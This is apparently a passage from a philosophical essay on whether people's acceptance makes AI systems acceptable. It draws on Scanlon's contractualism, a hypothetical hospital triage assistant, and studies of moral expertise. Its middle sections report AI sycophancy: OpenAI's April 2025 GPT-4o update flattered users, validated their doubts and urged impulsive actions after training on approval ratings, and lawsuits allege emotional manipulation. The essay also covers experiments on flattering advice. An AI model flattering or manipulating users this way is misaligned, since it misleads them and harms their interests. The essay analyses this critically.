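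### Scanlon's test and why a survey can't run it

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon relies least on what people actually accept. On his view, an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. To apply the test, one works out the burdens each principle would place on people in different positions, then compares the strongest individual objections. A person can reasonably reject a principle if it burdens her heavily and an alternative would burden nobody as much. Objections must rest on reasons that anyone in that position would have, such as pain or lack of freedom, not on personal taste.

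Suikkanen's *Contractualism* explains the test with one of Scanlon's examples. During the World Cup final, equipment in a transmitter room falls on a man named Jones and gives him extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes, which would annoy millions of viewers. Scanlon would interrupt it, although a poll of the viewers could easily have produced the opposite answer. Jones's objection to waiting is much stronger than any single viewer's objection to missing part of the match, and the test does not allow adding the viewers' objections together.

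The same reasoning can go against a patient who complains. Suppose a man with a sprained ankle is furious because he waits four hours while the triage assistant keeps ranking others above him. Any rule that got him seen much sooner would make someone with a heart attack wait longer, and that person's objection would be stronger than his. So although he rejects the rule that sicker patients go first, he can't reasonably do so. By contrast, a woman whose emergency the assistant missed could reasonably reject a rule that allows the hospital to conceal the software from patients. She could object that she never knew to ask for a second look, when a sign on the wall would have been enough to tell her. She could reasonably reject the rule even if she had ticked "don't mind" on a questionnaire the week before.

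Scanlon's test concerns hypothetical acceptance, or what people would have sufficient reason to accept, while a survey records what they actually accept. Suikkanen gives two reasons for not using actual agreement. First, people disagree so much that there may be no principles everyone accepts. Second, some people are so self-sacrificing that they agree to terms that are very bad for them, and if actual agreement were the test, it would be right to treat them badly. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, regrets calling his theory "contractualism" because the name suggests that morality rests on actual or hypothetical agreement. He thinks morality rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles.

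Surveys can still supply material for the test, because patients who are asked why they object may reveal a burden that the ethics board had not thought of. But the content of their objection matters much more than the percentage who object. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) defends a similar view of AI systems in general, arguing that their standards should get their authority from a fair and impartial agreement between people with different values, not from a sum of preferences.

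People's objections also depend on whether they raise them before or after learning what happened to them. Suikkanen discusses a case by the philosopher Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless they all get one of two vaccines. The first is certain to save every child's life but will leave each child with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Beforehand, the second vaccine offers every child better prospects. Afterwards, about a thousand children will have died, and their objection is stronger than any child's objection to a paralysed leg. Most people favour the second vaccine, which suggests that objections should be judged by prospects. However, judging by prospects could also justify forcing a few people, chosen at random, into dangerous medical experiments that benefit everyone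 else, and philosophers have not settled which standpoint is right. Residents who have never needed the emergency department might welcome an assistant that shortens most waits but occasionally misses an emergency. The family of a patient whose emergency it missed would probably disagree, and a survey of both groups would not show whose standpoint to adopt.

This shows the main weakness of the argument from legitimacy. If justification requires everyone's actual acceptance, the man with the sprained ankle can veto the triage assistant. Scanlon makes a related criticism of the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who would test moral rules against each person's own values. Under that test, one person who thinks that certain people don't deserve help could block any duty to help them. If hypothetical acceptance is enough, the hospital doesn't seem to need to ask anyone. The ethics board could list and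 compare the burdens itself, and the argument would then support relying on careful experts instead of letting affected people judge. The board would also have to decide which objections are reasonable. In *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, Darwall challenges Scanlon to explain what makes a ground for rejection reasonable, and people with different moral theories will answer that differently.

Defenders can reply, with Habermas, that the board doesn't know all the burdens until people describe them, which is true but repeats the argument from knowledge. A better reply is that the hospital owes a justification to each person affected. If the board reaches the right answer and tells no one, it has not justified anything to the patient in ninth place. He is entitled to know that software ranks him, to hear why, and to have someone answer his objection, even if the answer is that he must wait.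 He would not have a veto, but the hospital could not have introduced its assistant the way it did.

### The argument from motivation

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that hundreds of ethics guidelines have had little effect on the AI systems companies build because most modern AI is built for profit, and a moral theory gives companies no business reason to pay for a feature. They argue that users' wishes do give companies a reason, because people are more willing to trust and use systems they consider ethically designed. They conclude that designers should find out which ethical principles users value and start with those, and they tried to identify these principles with a choice experiment in four countries.

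This argument is about what companies will build. To show what is right, it needs a further premise, such as that users generally want what is right. Carroll and colleagues' advice shows why that premise is doubtful. Their respondents gave the least weight to sustainability and solidarity, and the paper suggests that developers of health systems for Western users can appropriately give these two lower priority. Respondents were told that solidarity included respect for workers' rights and sustainability included protection of the natural environment. Many of the people who would lose if developers neglected these values do not use the system, so a developer who studies only users' preferences will not learn what they want.

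The same problem is worse with the triage assistant. The hospital buys it and nurses use it, so a vendor that builds what sells will try to please the administrators who sign the contract, then perhaps the nurses. Patients don't choose the product and can't switch to another vendor, so the commercial incentive that Carroll and colleagues rely on gives the vendor little reason to please them.

Even where the incentive works, it encourages companies to look ethical, which they can do without being ethical. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it with greenwashing, in which a company advertises its concern for the environment while harming it. If users can't check whether a chatbot protects their data, a privacy slogan may attract as many users as real protection would, and cost the company much less.

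Carroll and colleagues could reply that a principle protects nobody if no company follows it. This is a good reason to care about what users want, provided that somebody has already established which principles are worth following. Governments, companies and other organisations had done so before the experiment, since the eleven principles that respondents weighed came from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's review of guidelines those organisations had published.

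Their argument also applies mainly where there are no binding rules. A company that faces a fine for ignoring a requirement has a motive to meet it whether or not its users care. Carroll and colleagues do not oppose such rules. They found that the largest group of respondents showed little interest in any principle except responsibility, and they take this as support for regulation and legal liability, which rely on oversight by someone other than the users.

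### Evidence, requirement or definition

"Affected people should judge" can mean at least three things, which differ in what they imply once the patients have made up their minds about the triage assistant:

| Claim | If the patients accept the assistant | If the patients reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance is evidence of acceptability | This is a reason to think it acceptable, which other evidence can outweigh | This is a reason to look for what is wrong |
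| Acceptance is necessary for acceptability | It may still be unacceptable | It is unacceptable |
| Acceptance constitutes acceptability | It is acceptable | It is unacceptable |

The argument from knowledge supports treating affected people's judgments as evidence of whether a system is acceptable, but the strength of that evidence varies. A nurse's approval of a ranking system is stronger evidence if she has used it for six months of night shifts, knows how often it is wrong, and could have refused to use it than if she has only seen a vendor's demonstration. High ratings for a chatbot that flatters its users are very weak evidence, because the flattery would produce them even if the chatbot were bad.

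The more demanding versions of the argument from legitimacy support the claim that the people affected by a system must accept it. This is plausible for systems that each person can refuse separately. A woman who doesn't want a program to check her breast scan can decline, and the hospital can still offer it to others. The claim is much less plausible for a system that has to rank every patient, because someone has to decide how many patients must accept it, and requiring all of them to do so would prevent the hospital from ranking anyone. It is more defensible to require that patients have had a real chance to learn about the system and contest it, which a hospital can ensure even if some of them still object.

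The most ambitious claim is that acceptance constitutes acceptability. If it is true, patients as a group cannot be mistaken about whether the assistant is acceptable, and the ethics board has nothing to add. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. One way to test the claim is to ask the same question about the assistant: do patients accept it because it is acceptable, or is it acceptable because they accept it?

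If patients accept an AI assistant because it is acceptable, they are responding to features of the assistant, such as its speed in finding emergencies and a nurse's ability to overrule it. Those features make the assistant acceptable whether or not patients notice them, and the patients' acceptance is evidence that it is acceptable.

If the assistant is instead acceptable because patients accept it, an undecided patient who wants to know whether he ought to accept it has nothing to find out until he and the others decide. A vendor could also make a dangerous assistant acceptable with a good advertising campaign. On this view, the Louisiana communities that nominated sites for a "chemical facility" would have made a uranium plant acceptable without knowing what it was.

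Defenders will say that only informed and unforced acceptance counts. That answers the uranium plant example, but they then have to explain why information matters. One explanation is that informed people are more likely to notice what is good or bad about a plant, so their acceptance is again evidence of whether the plant is acceptable. Another is that deceiving people is disrespectful, but then at least one moral standard, the one against deception, does not depend on what people accept.

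According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon holds that an act's wrongness consists in its being unjustifiable to others. He can answer the Euthyphro question because the burden a principle places on someone makes it reasonable to reject, and that burden exists whatever people say in a survey. Critics ask whether the burden alone would then explain why the act is wrong, which would make the appeal to rejection redundant. Neither side of this dispute supports the view that people's actual acceptance makes a system acceptable.

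In some matters, though, a person's say-so settles the question. If a woman with depression lets a chatbot remember her diagnosis, knowing what the company will do with it, her permission is a large part of what makes this acceptable. The same goes for whether it calls her by her first name. She has authority over these decisions because they concern her own affairs. The ranking in the emergency department is different because it also determines how long other people wait.

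Moral relativism might seem to support the general claim. Relativists hold that moral judgements are true or false only relative to some group's standards, so there is no further standard by which a whole society could be wrong to accept something. People often cite differences between countries as support for relativism. In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, for example, respondents in China gave privacy much less weight than respondents in Australia, Germany and the United States.

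Such differences don't establish relativism, since people can disagree about a question that has a right answer. Some of the disagreement may also be about what a shared value requires, rather than about basic values. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) imagine two people arguing about a polluting factory. One defends it because jobs are good for the community, and the other opposes it because pollution is bad for the community.

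A relativist also has to say which group's standards count. Nurses, patients, the city and the country may have different standards, and people within each group disagree. If the majority's standards decide, a minority of patients who protest that the assistant treats them unfairly are wrong by definition until they persuade the majority. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) avoids this kind of result. It considers aligning AI with the principles of justice that a society endorses, but only if those principles have the right kind of support, and it discusses excluding principles that serve harmful or oppressive ends. A thorough relativist can't adopt such limits, because they apply whether or not a society accepts them.

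Relativism would not necessarily put affected people in charge either. If the members of a society firmly believe that doctors should decide how to run an emergency department, a relativist has to conclude that the doctors should decide.

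## When people approve of systems that harm them or others

People can like an AI system that is bad for them, so their acceptance is not enough to make it acceptable. The companion chatbot that praises a user's plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine is an invented example. In April 2025 OpenAI released a real model with a similar fault, and the company later explained how users' approval had helped to cause that fault.

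### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company improves such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it, among other things. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

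OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Someone asks whether to leave a steady job tomorrow to sell candles. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

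- candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The totals are equal when 0.6*w* = 0.2, so the flattering answer wins once approval has more than a third of the weight.

| Weight of approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Nobody in this example decided to reward flattery, and the main signal favours the candid answer throughout. Yet raising the weight of approval from 0.3 to 0.4 reverses the result. Real training combines more signals, but the same thing can happen.

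Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective remarks were reason enough to hold back an update with good results, and it chose to launch.

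The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them into impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since said the launch was "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were a weaker check than they seemed because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback used to train the updated model. A model trained to get approval should do well on a test of approval even if it has not become more useful.

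OpenAI's expert criteria also failed in this case, so it was not clearly a victory for experts over users. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but nobody had made that norm a test that updates had to pass. Many users also objected once the update reached everyone. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The brief approval of a small group therefore conflicted with both the wider experience of users and the experts' doubts.

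This makes sense if a click measures whether a person accepts a single answer. Someone can enjoy a compliment and still tire of a model that opens every reply with one. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of complaints about ChatGPT, many users found its flattery irritating rather than harmful. Others described more serious consequences, such as bad advice on home maintenance or worsening anxiety about their health.

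*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude. Users tended to rate conversations favourably when these could disempower them, for example by distorting their beliefs about reality. In some conversations, users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs because of the model, and their ratings suggest they were unaware of it.

### Experiments on flattering advice

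The failed update shows that flattery can pass a test of approval, but it doesn't show how flattery affects people. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on these effects with 1,604 participants in the United States. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added another experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants.

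They first measured how often 11 AI models side with people who have behaved badly. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post, the community had judged the writer to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

In the first experiment, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read an AI reply that backed them or agreed with the community. Half of the replies had a warm, human-like style and half a neutral one. In the experiment added in 2026, the researchers used the neutral replies but told some participants that a person had written them. In the live experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's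 actions as justified or unjustified.

The table shows how the average ratings of people who received flattering replies differed from those of people who received critical ones:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, style varied | 804 | +62% | −28% | +9% |
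| Imagined dispute, stated author varied | 801 | +43% | −21% | +15% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% | +9% |

In the live chats, participants who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale for being in the right, and about half a point lower for willingness to make amends. They also said they were 13 percent more likely to use the model again for similar questions. A developer who chose between the two models by ratings of likely reuse would choose the one that left people less willing to apologise.

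It is less certain that the flattering model also harmed participants. In the imagined disputes, the community had already judged the person to be in the wrong. In the live chats, the researchers heard only the participant's side, and the critical model's replies blamed every participant. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and the flattering model's replies to them may have been accurate.

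The experiments also had no neutral model. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that readers often took neutral replies as agreement. Without a neutral comparison, the differences could come partly from how people reacted to criticism, and preferring praise to condemnation is less worrying than preferring it to balanced advice.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, which the earlier experiments had not done. In a study of 1,099 people, participants did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, after one conversation with the flattering AI than after one with the neutral AI. This is a reason to doubt that agreement alone produced all of the earlier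 effects, although blaming someone is not quite the same as refusing to apologise.

People still preferred flattery in the fairer comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, all unlabelled, and choose one to continue with. Most of them, 54.6 percent, chose the flattering AI. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

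In another study, 1,364 people were assigned to discuss personal problems with one of the three AIs over three weeks, or to use none. By the end, users of the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral AI. They did not spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. But users could hardly report such an effect when they rate a chatbot. Each conversation felt helpful, and a person who becomes slightly less content with her friends can't know how content she would have been without the flattery.

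### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

After the rollback, GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the warmth and creative support users had asked for, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

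OpenAI had removed the flattering update months before the protests began, and the protesters gave many reasons other than missing the flattery. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts on X from August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work and other practical tasks. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice. Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

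Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts and used a language model to sort them. Among the 22,879 codable posts that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, the shares were:

| Reason | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of the answers | 31% |
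| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and shared working history | 11% |

A post could count towards two reasons. Several of the reasons concern how OpenAI treated its customers, and would apply even if GPT-4o had been a mediocre model.

The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) argued that the figure of 0.1 percent was misleading because OpenAI had counted free users, who could not select GPT-4o. By the movement's figure of about 800 million users, 0.1 percent would still be 800,000 people. The press release also complained that users got 15 days' notice after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised plenty. It said that the model helped some neurodivergent people cope with everyday life, and that newer models did not replace it.

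The complaint about notice is persuasive whatever one thinks of GPT-4o, because a person who has built a working routine around a tool needs time to build another. The evidence of benefits is weaker. In the movement's survey of 604 people, 47 percent of those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid said their therapists viewed this positively. But campaigners ran the survey, and users the model had harmed had little reason to answer it. The press release also says Lai proved that the revolt was predictable, but the study found only that posts describing a forced loss of choice more often demanded rights. The most striking figure, 51.6 percent, is based on 31 posts.

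The protest was still going in October 2026, when 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reported 23,930 signatures on a petition. It also described a vigil by more than thirty people outside OpenAI's headquarters in February. The campaigners have asked for less over time. At first they wanted OpenAI to keep the model in ChatGPT. In early February, shortly before the withdrawal, some began asking the company to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it. Some would now settle for a promise not to delete the weights.

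OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Several families have sued the company, and seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations, according to 量子位. A court has to decide whether those claims are true, but if even some are, other users' gratitude doesn't cancel the harm. People seriously harmed by a chatbot are also unlikely to join a campaign to keep it, so we can't tell from the campaign's testimonials how many there are.

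VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* reports that one critic went further and saw the campaign itself as evidence that something was wrong, because the model had catered to people so well that they resisted its retirement. This may be true of some campaigners, but as a general argument it is unfair because it leaves users no way to defend a model they like. OpenAI can withdraw the model as unpopular if they say nothing, and critics can take any protest as a sign that they need protection.

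A better approach is to check what users say. Many called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested whether the models had lost empathy and found that they had not. That counts against one of the users' explanations, but it does not show that users lost nothing. For example, a novelist whose prompts stop working has a real complaint that a measure of empathy would not detect.

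### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about whether to take people's approval at face value when their circumstances have shaped it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster illustrated adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A preference is adaptive, in his sense, if a person formed it because the alternatives were out of reach and didn't notice doing so. The term doesn't cover someone who deliberately learns to be content with less, or someone who has tried grapes and dislikes them.

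The economist Amartya Sen used the idea to criticise measures of welfare based on satisfaction. People who have been poor for a long time often adjust their hopes to what seems possible, so they may report that they are content while they are hungry or ill. Sen cited a survey in India in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health but hardly any of the widows did, and Sen did not conclude from this that the widows were healthier.

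In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala. The kiln paid men more and reserved the better jobs for them. Jayamma did not protest, because she took this to be how things were.

People can come to accept an AI system in the same way. A woman with depression who can't afford a therapist may decide that a chatbot is all she needs. Her high rating would partly reflect how little help she has learned to expect, and a hospital that cited it as proof that chatbots can replace therapists would be making the mistake Sen described. The critic of the GPT-4o campaign had a different process in mind, in which the product itself creates users' desire for it. The woman needs better options, whereas a product that manipulates its users needs to be changed.

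Critics usually reply that discounting adaptive preferences licenses paternalism. Everyone's preferences are shaped by their circumstances, so anyone who wants to overrule other people can say that those people's preferences have adapted. The philosopher Uma Narayan objects to treating women who follow restrictive customs, such as veiling, as dupes, because many of them see the drawbacks clearly and are making the best trade-off available. The woman with the chatbot may be doing the same, and taking it away because she ought to want a therapist would leave her with neither.

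Experts adapt as well. An ethics board at a hospital that has never been able to hire enough nurses may come to see a software ranking as good care. Companies also have their own interests. OpenAI saves effort when it retires an old model, so it should not be the only judge of whether the model's users have healthy preferences.

Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that governments should secure people's options and leave the choice to them. Someone with plenty of food, for example, may still choose to fast. On this view, suspecting that a preference is adaptive is a reason to offer people something better and see what they choose. Ibrahim and colleagues did something like this when they offered people balanced and challenging AIs alongside the flattering one. More than half still chose the flattering one, so a lack of alternatives does not explain their preference, although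 they had only three exchanges with each AI.

When people with few options adapt, they ask for less, so their contentment is weak evidence that a system is good, while their complaints deserve more attention than usual. If patients who are used to waiting six hours object to the triage assistant, the hospital can't dismiss them as expecting too much.

### Cars that people want others to buy

Paternalism is a worry when a system affects only the person who accepts it, but most systems also affect others. In live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, every participant described a conflict with someone who took no part in the conversation and gave no ratings. If the participant decided not to apologise, the other person bore some of the harm.

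In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan showed that the same person can give different answers about driverless cars as a buyer and as a member of the public. In six online surveys, they asked 1,928 people in the United States about cars facing an unavoidable crash. In one survey, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

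Respondents then rated how likely they were to buy such a car, on a scale from 0 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that would protect its passengers, and 19 for one that would sacrifice the respondent and a family member to save twenty pedestrians. Respondents still approved of the car that saved more lives and hoped that other people would drive it.

Respondents could approve of cars that minimise deaths and still prefer to buy one that protects its passengers without being confused. A pedestrian is safer if every car minimises deaths, but a passenger is safer if her own car puts her first, so each person does best when everyone else buys the car that minimises deaths and she does not. If everyone reasons this way, however, manufacturers sell only cars that protect their passengers, and pedestrians face the cars that most respondents had judged less moral.

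A company could accurately report that people accept the self-protective car if it measured sales, or that they don't if it asked about morality. Carroll and colleagues advise starting from what users value, which would favour the buyers' answer here because the pedestrians at risk are not the car's customers.

Regulation could in principle solve the problem by making every car follow the same rule, but Bonnefon and colleagues found that people were less willing to buy driverless cars under such a law. The median likelihood of buying one was 59 without the law and 21 with it. If driverless cars turn out to be much safer than human drivers, a law that keeps people from buying them could cause more deaths than it prevents.

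The surveys concern imagined purchases and a kind of crash that real cars may almost never face, so the numbers do not predict sales. Some of the same researchers later put such dilemmas to millions of people in an online game called the Moral Machine. The conflict between buyers and bystanders also arises outside of car crashes. An employer may like software that pushes warehouse staff to work faster, and a landlord may like software that rejects risky tenants, though neither would want such software used on them.

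### Conditions for acceptance to count

These cases suggest that people's acceptance of a system is still good evidence in its favor under four conditions, each harder to meet than it sounds: they know what the system does to them, they could have chosen something else, they have lived with it for a while, and others it affects have also been asked for their views.

To protect people, information about an AI system has to describe its effects. In the experiment that varied the stated author of a reply, participants rated replies lower when they believed an AI had written them, but those replies influenced them just as much. An "AI-generated" label would therefore not have protected them. A warning that regular users became less satisfied with their friends might protect people better, but Ibrahim and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether such warnings change people's choices.

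Alternatives count only if people can use them. A new model does not replace an old one for somebody whose work depends on the old one's behavior. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions of GPT-4o before it disappeared, which suggests that they did not regard OpenAI's other models as equivalents. An emergency patient may have no alternative at all. If he tolerates the triage assistant, that is weak evidence of its quality, and the hospital needs other evidence, such as how often the assistant misses an emergency.

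More time would have helped OpenAI, since a problem its A/B tests missed was obvious within days of the launch. But people's judgement does not always become more reliable with time. After a year with a flattering chatbot, a user may judge it by standards it helped form. Researchers who want to know whether such a chatbot is good for people should also ask those who stopped using it, and compare users with similar people who never started.

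Including non-users means asking the friend as well as the person who consulted the chatbot, and pedestrians as well as car buyers. Researchers can't ask some non-users, such as the future generations who will live near today's nuclear waste, so someone has to speak for them. The people researchers can ask will often disagree, and a majority vote would let many satisfied users override the few people who are badly hurt.

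If a system affects almost nobody but its user, meeting the other three conditions nearly settles whether it is acceptable. A man who knows that a chatbot flatters him, has tried a more candid one and still prefers the flattery after a year is entitled to keep it, even if his friends think it is bad for him. But his acceptance does not settle whether the company should make flattery the default for hundreds of millions of people who have never been told about it.

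## Whether experts judge values better than the public

If people's approval can mislead, a hospital might prefer to rely on experts. Whether that is wise depends on what the experts know. The engineer who built the triage assistant, the philosopher on the ethics board and the patient who has spent nights in the waiting room each know different things about it.

### Three kinds of expertise

Technical knowledge is about what a system does. Engineers and clinicians can test how often the assistant misses an emergency. If it misses three in a hundred emergencies, patients who think it misses none are wrong. But the tests don't show whether that is too many.

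Skill in moral reasoning is the ability to see how judgements fit together. Suppose the hospital promises never to save money by making a sick person wait, then adjusts the assistant so that the hospital can employ fewer nurses at night. Someone trained in moral argument will notice the conflict and can show that the hospital has to give up either the promise or the saving, but her training doesn't tell her which it should be.

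People affected by an AI system know from experience what it is like to live with. A patient with sickle cell disease may know from earlier visits that staff tend to doubt his pain, so he will find it hard to challenge a low ranking from a computer. His testimony is good evidence that this burden exists and is heavy for him, but it can't establish how many patients share it.

Engineers can estimate how much an AI assistant would shorten waits and how many emergencies it would miss, philosophers can check the reasoning, and patients can describe the waiting, but none of this settles whether shorter waits for most patients are worth one more missed emergency a year. Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014), in *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, draw on the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who separate a technical phase of decision-making from a political one. Technical experts have authority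 in the technical phase, while the wider decision belongs to the institutions responsible for policy. On this view, the engineers report the assistant's error rate, and someone else decides whether to install it.

### The dispute over moral experts

For much of the twentieth century, leading moral philosophers denied that they had any special role in deciding moral questions. C. D. Broad wrote that they have "no special information not available to the general public" about right and wrong. Singer (1972), in *Moral Experts*, disagreed. He argued that no society has a perfect and undisputed moral code, so a good person has to think problems through, which is difficult. Someone deciding whether to eat meat, for example, needs facts about animal suffering, farming methods, health and the food supply. She then has to pick out the relevant facts, combine them with her moral views and guard against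 her own liking for meat. Singer concluded that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time to think, can be expected to reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone without these advantages.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing right from wrong is mostly a matter of caring about it, so being honest doesn't make someone an expert in anything. Singer replied that caring isn't enough when values conflict. For example, someone overpaid by a rich man might have to choose between telling him and giving the extra money to famine relief.

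People who aren't philosophers can have many of the advantages Singer lists. A nurse with six months of paid leave to study triage would have the time and the information, and she could learn a good deal about moral argument. His case therefore favours people who have studied a problem over people who haven't, whatever their profession.

David Archard argued in 2011 that philosophers are not experts on morality, where an expert is someone who commands knowledge that others lack. He reasoned that philosophers ultimately base their theories on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and use, so they have no special command of the subject. He rejected several other familiar arguments for the same conclusion, such as that philosophers disagree too much to be experts or that morality isn't objective. He added that even if philosophers had some limited expertise,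 they should not want others to defer to it, because autonomy and democracy are valuable. He preferred that they coach people to see for themselves why one judgement is better than another.

Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, set out to refute the argument from common-sense morality. He also thought other people should follow philosophers' advice but, as Priaulx and colleagues point out, admitted that he gave no specific argument for this. So even if he is right that philosophers are moral experts, he has not shown that a hospital should defer to them.

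One good reason to doubt Archard's argument is that people can share a starting point without being equally good at working out what follows from it. Almost everyone can count, but few can prove a theorem about numbers. *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (Singer, 2015) gives a moral example. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet most do not condemn someone who fails to save a child in a poor country at a similar cost. Singer has argued that these beliefs are inconsistent, but he accepts that people could resolve this by giving up either one, even by deciding that it is fine to let the child in the pond drown.

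A philosopher can show people what a view commits them to, but they may still disagree about whether to accept it. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) also holds that philosophers help people make more informed choices without getting everyone to agree, because people can weigh the costs and benefits differently.

Priaulx and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from wrongly assuming that only a few people can have expertise and that it brings authority over everyone else. They compare moral judgement to speaking one's native language, which takes great skill even though almost everyone can do it, and some people do it better than others. Philosophers have additional skills, such as checking an argument for consistency. People who serve on ethics committees, whether nurses or philosophers, can also acquire tacit knowledge, which they can use but not fully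 put into words. Such knowledge is easy to overrule, as OpenAI did with the testers who said only that GPT-4o "felt" slightly off.

Most philosophers believe in moral expertise. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a study of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority also thought philosophical training contributes to it, though they disagreed about what it consists of. Philosophers have a stake in that conclusion. A hospital has good reason to put a philosopher on its ethics board, but none of these arguments shows that she should have the deciding vote.

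### Philosophers and irrelevant influences

If training improves moral judgement, it should make people less sensitive to irrelevant details, such as the order in which they read two cases. Experiments had shown that such details influence ordinary people's judgements. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, some philosophers replied that professionals would do better, which is known as the expertise defence.

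Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, tested this with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a person flips a switch to divert a runaway boxcar from five people to a sidetrack, where it kills one. In the other, the person saves the five by pushing a hiker in front of the boxcar or dropping someone onto the track through a trapdoor.

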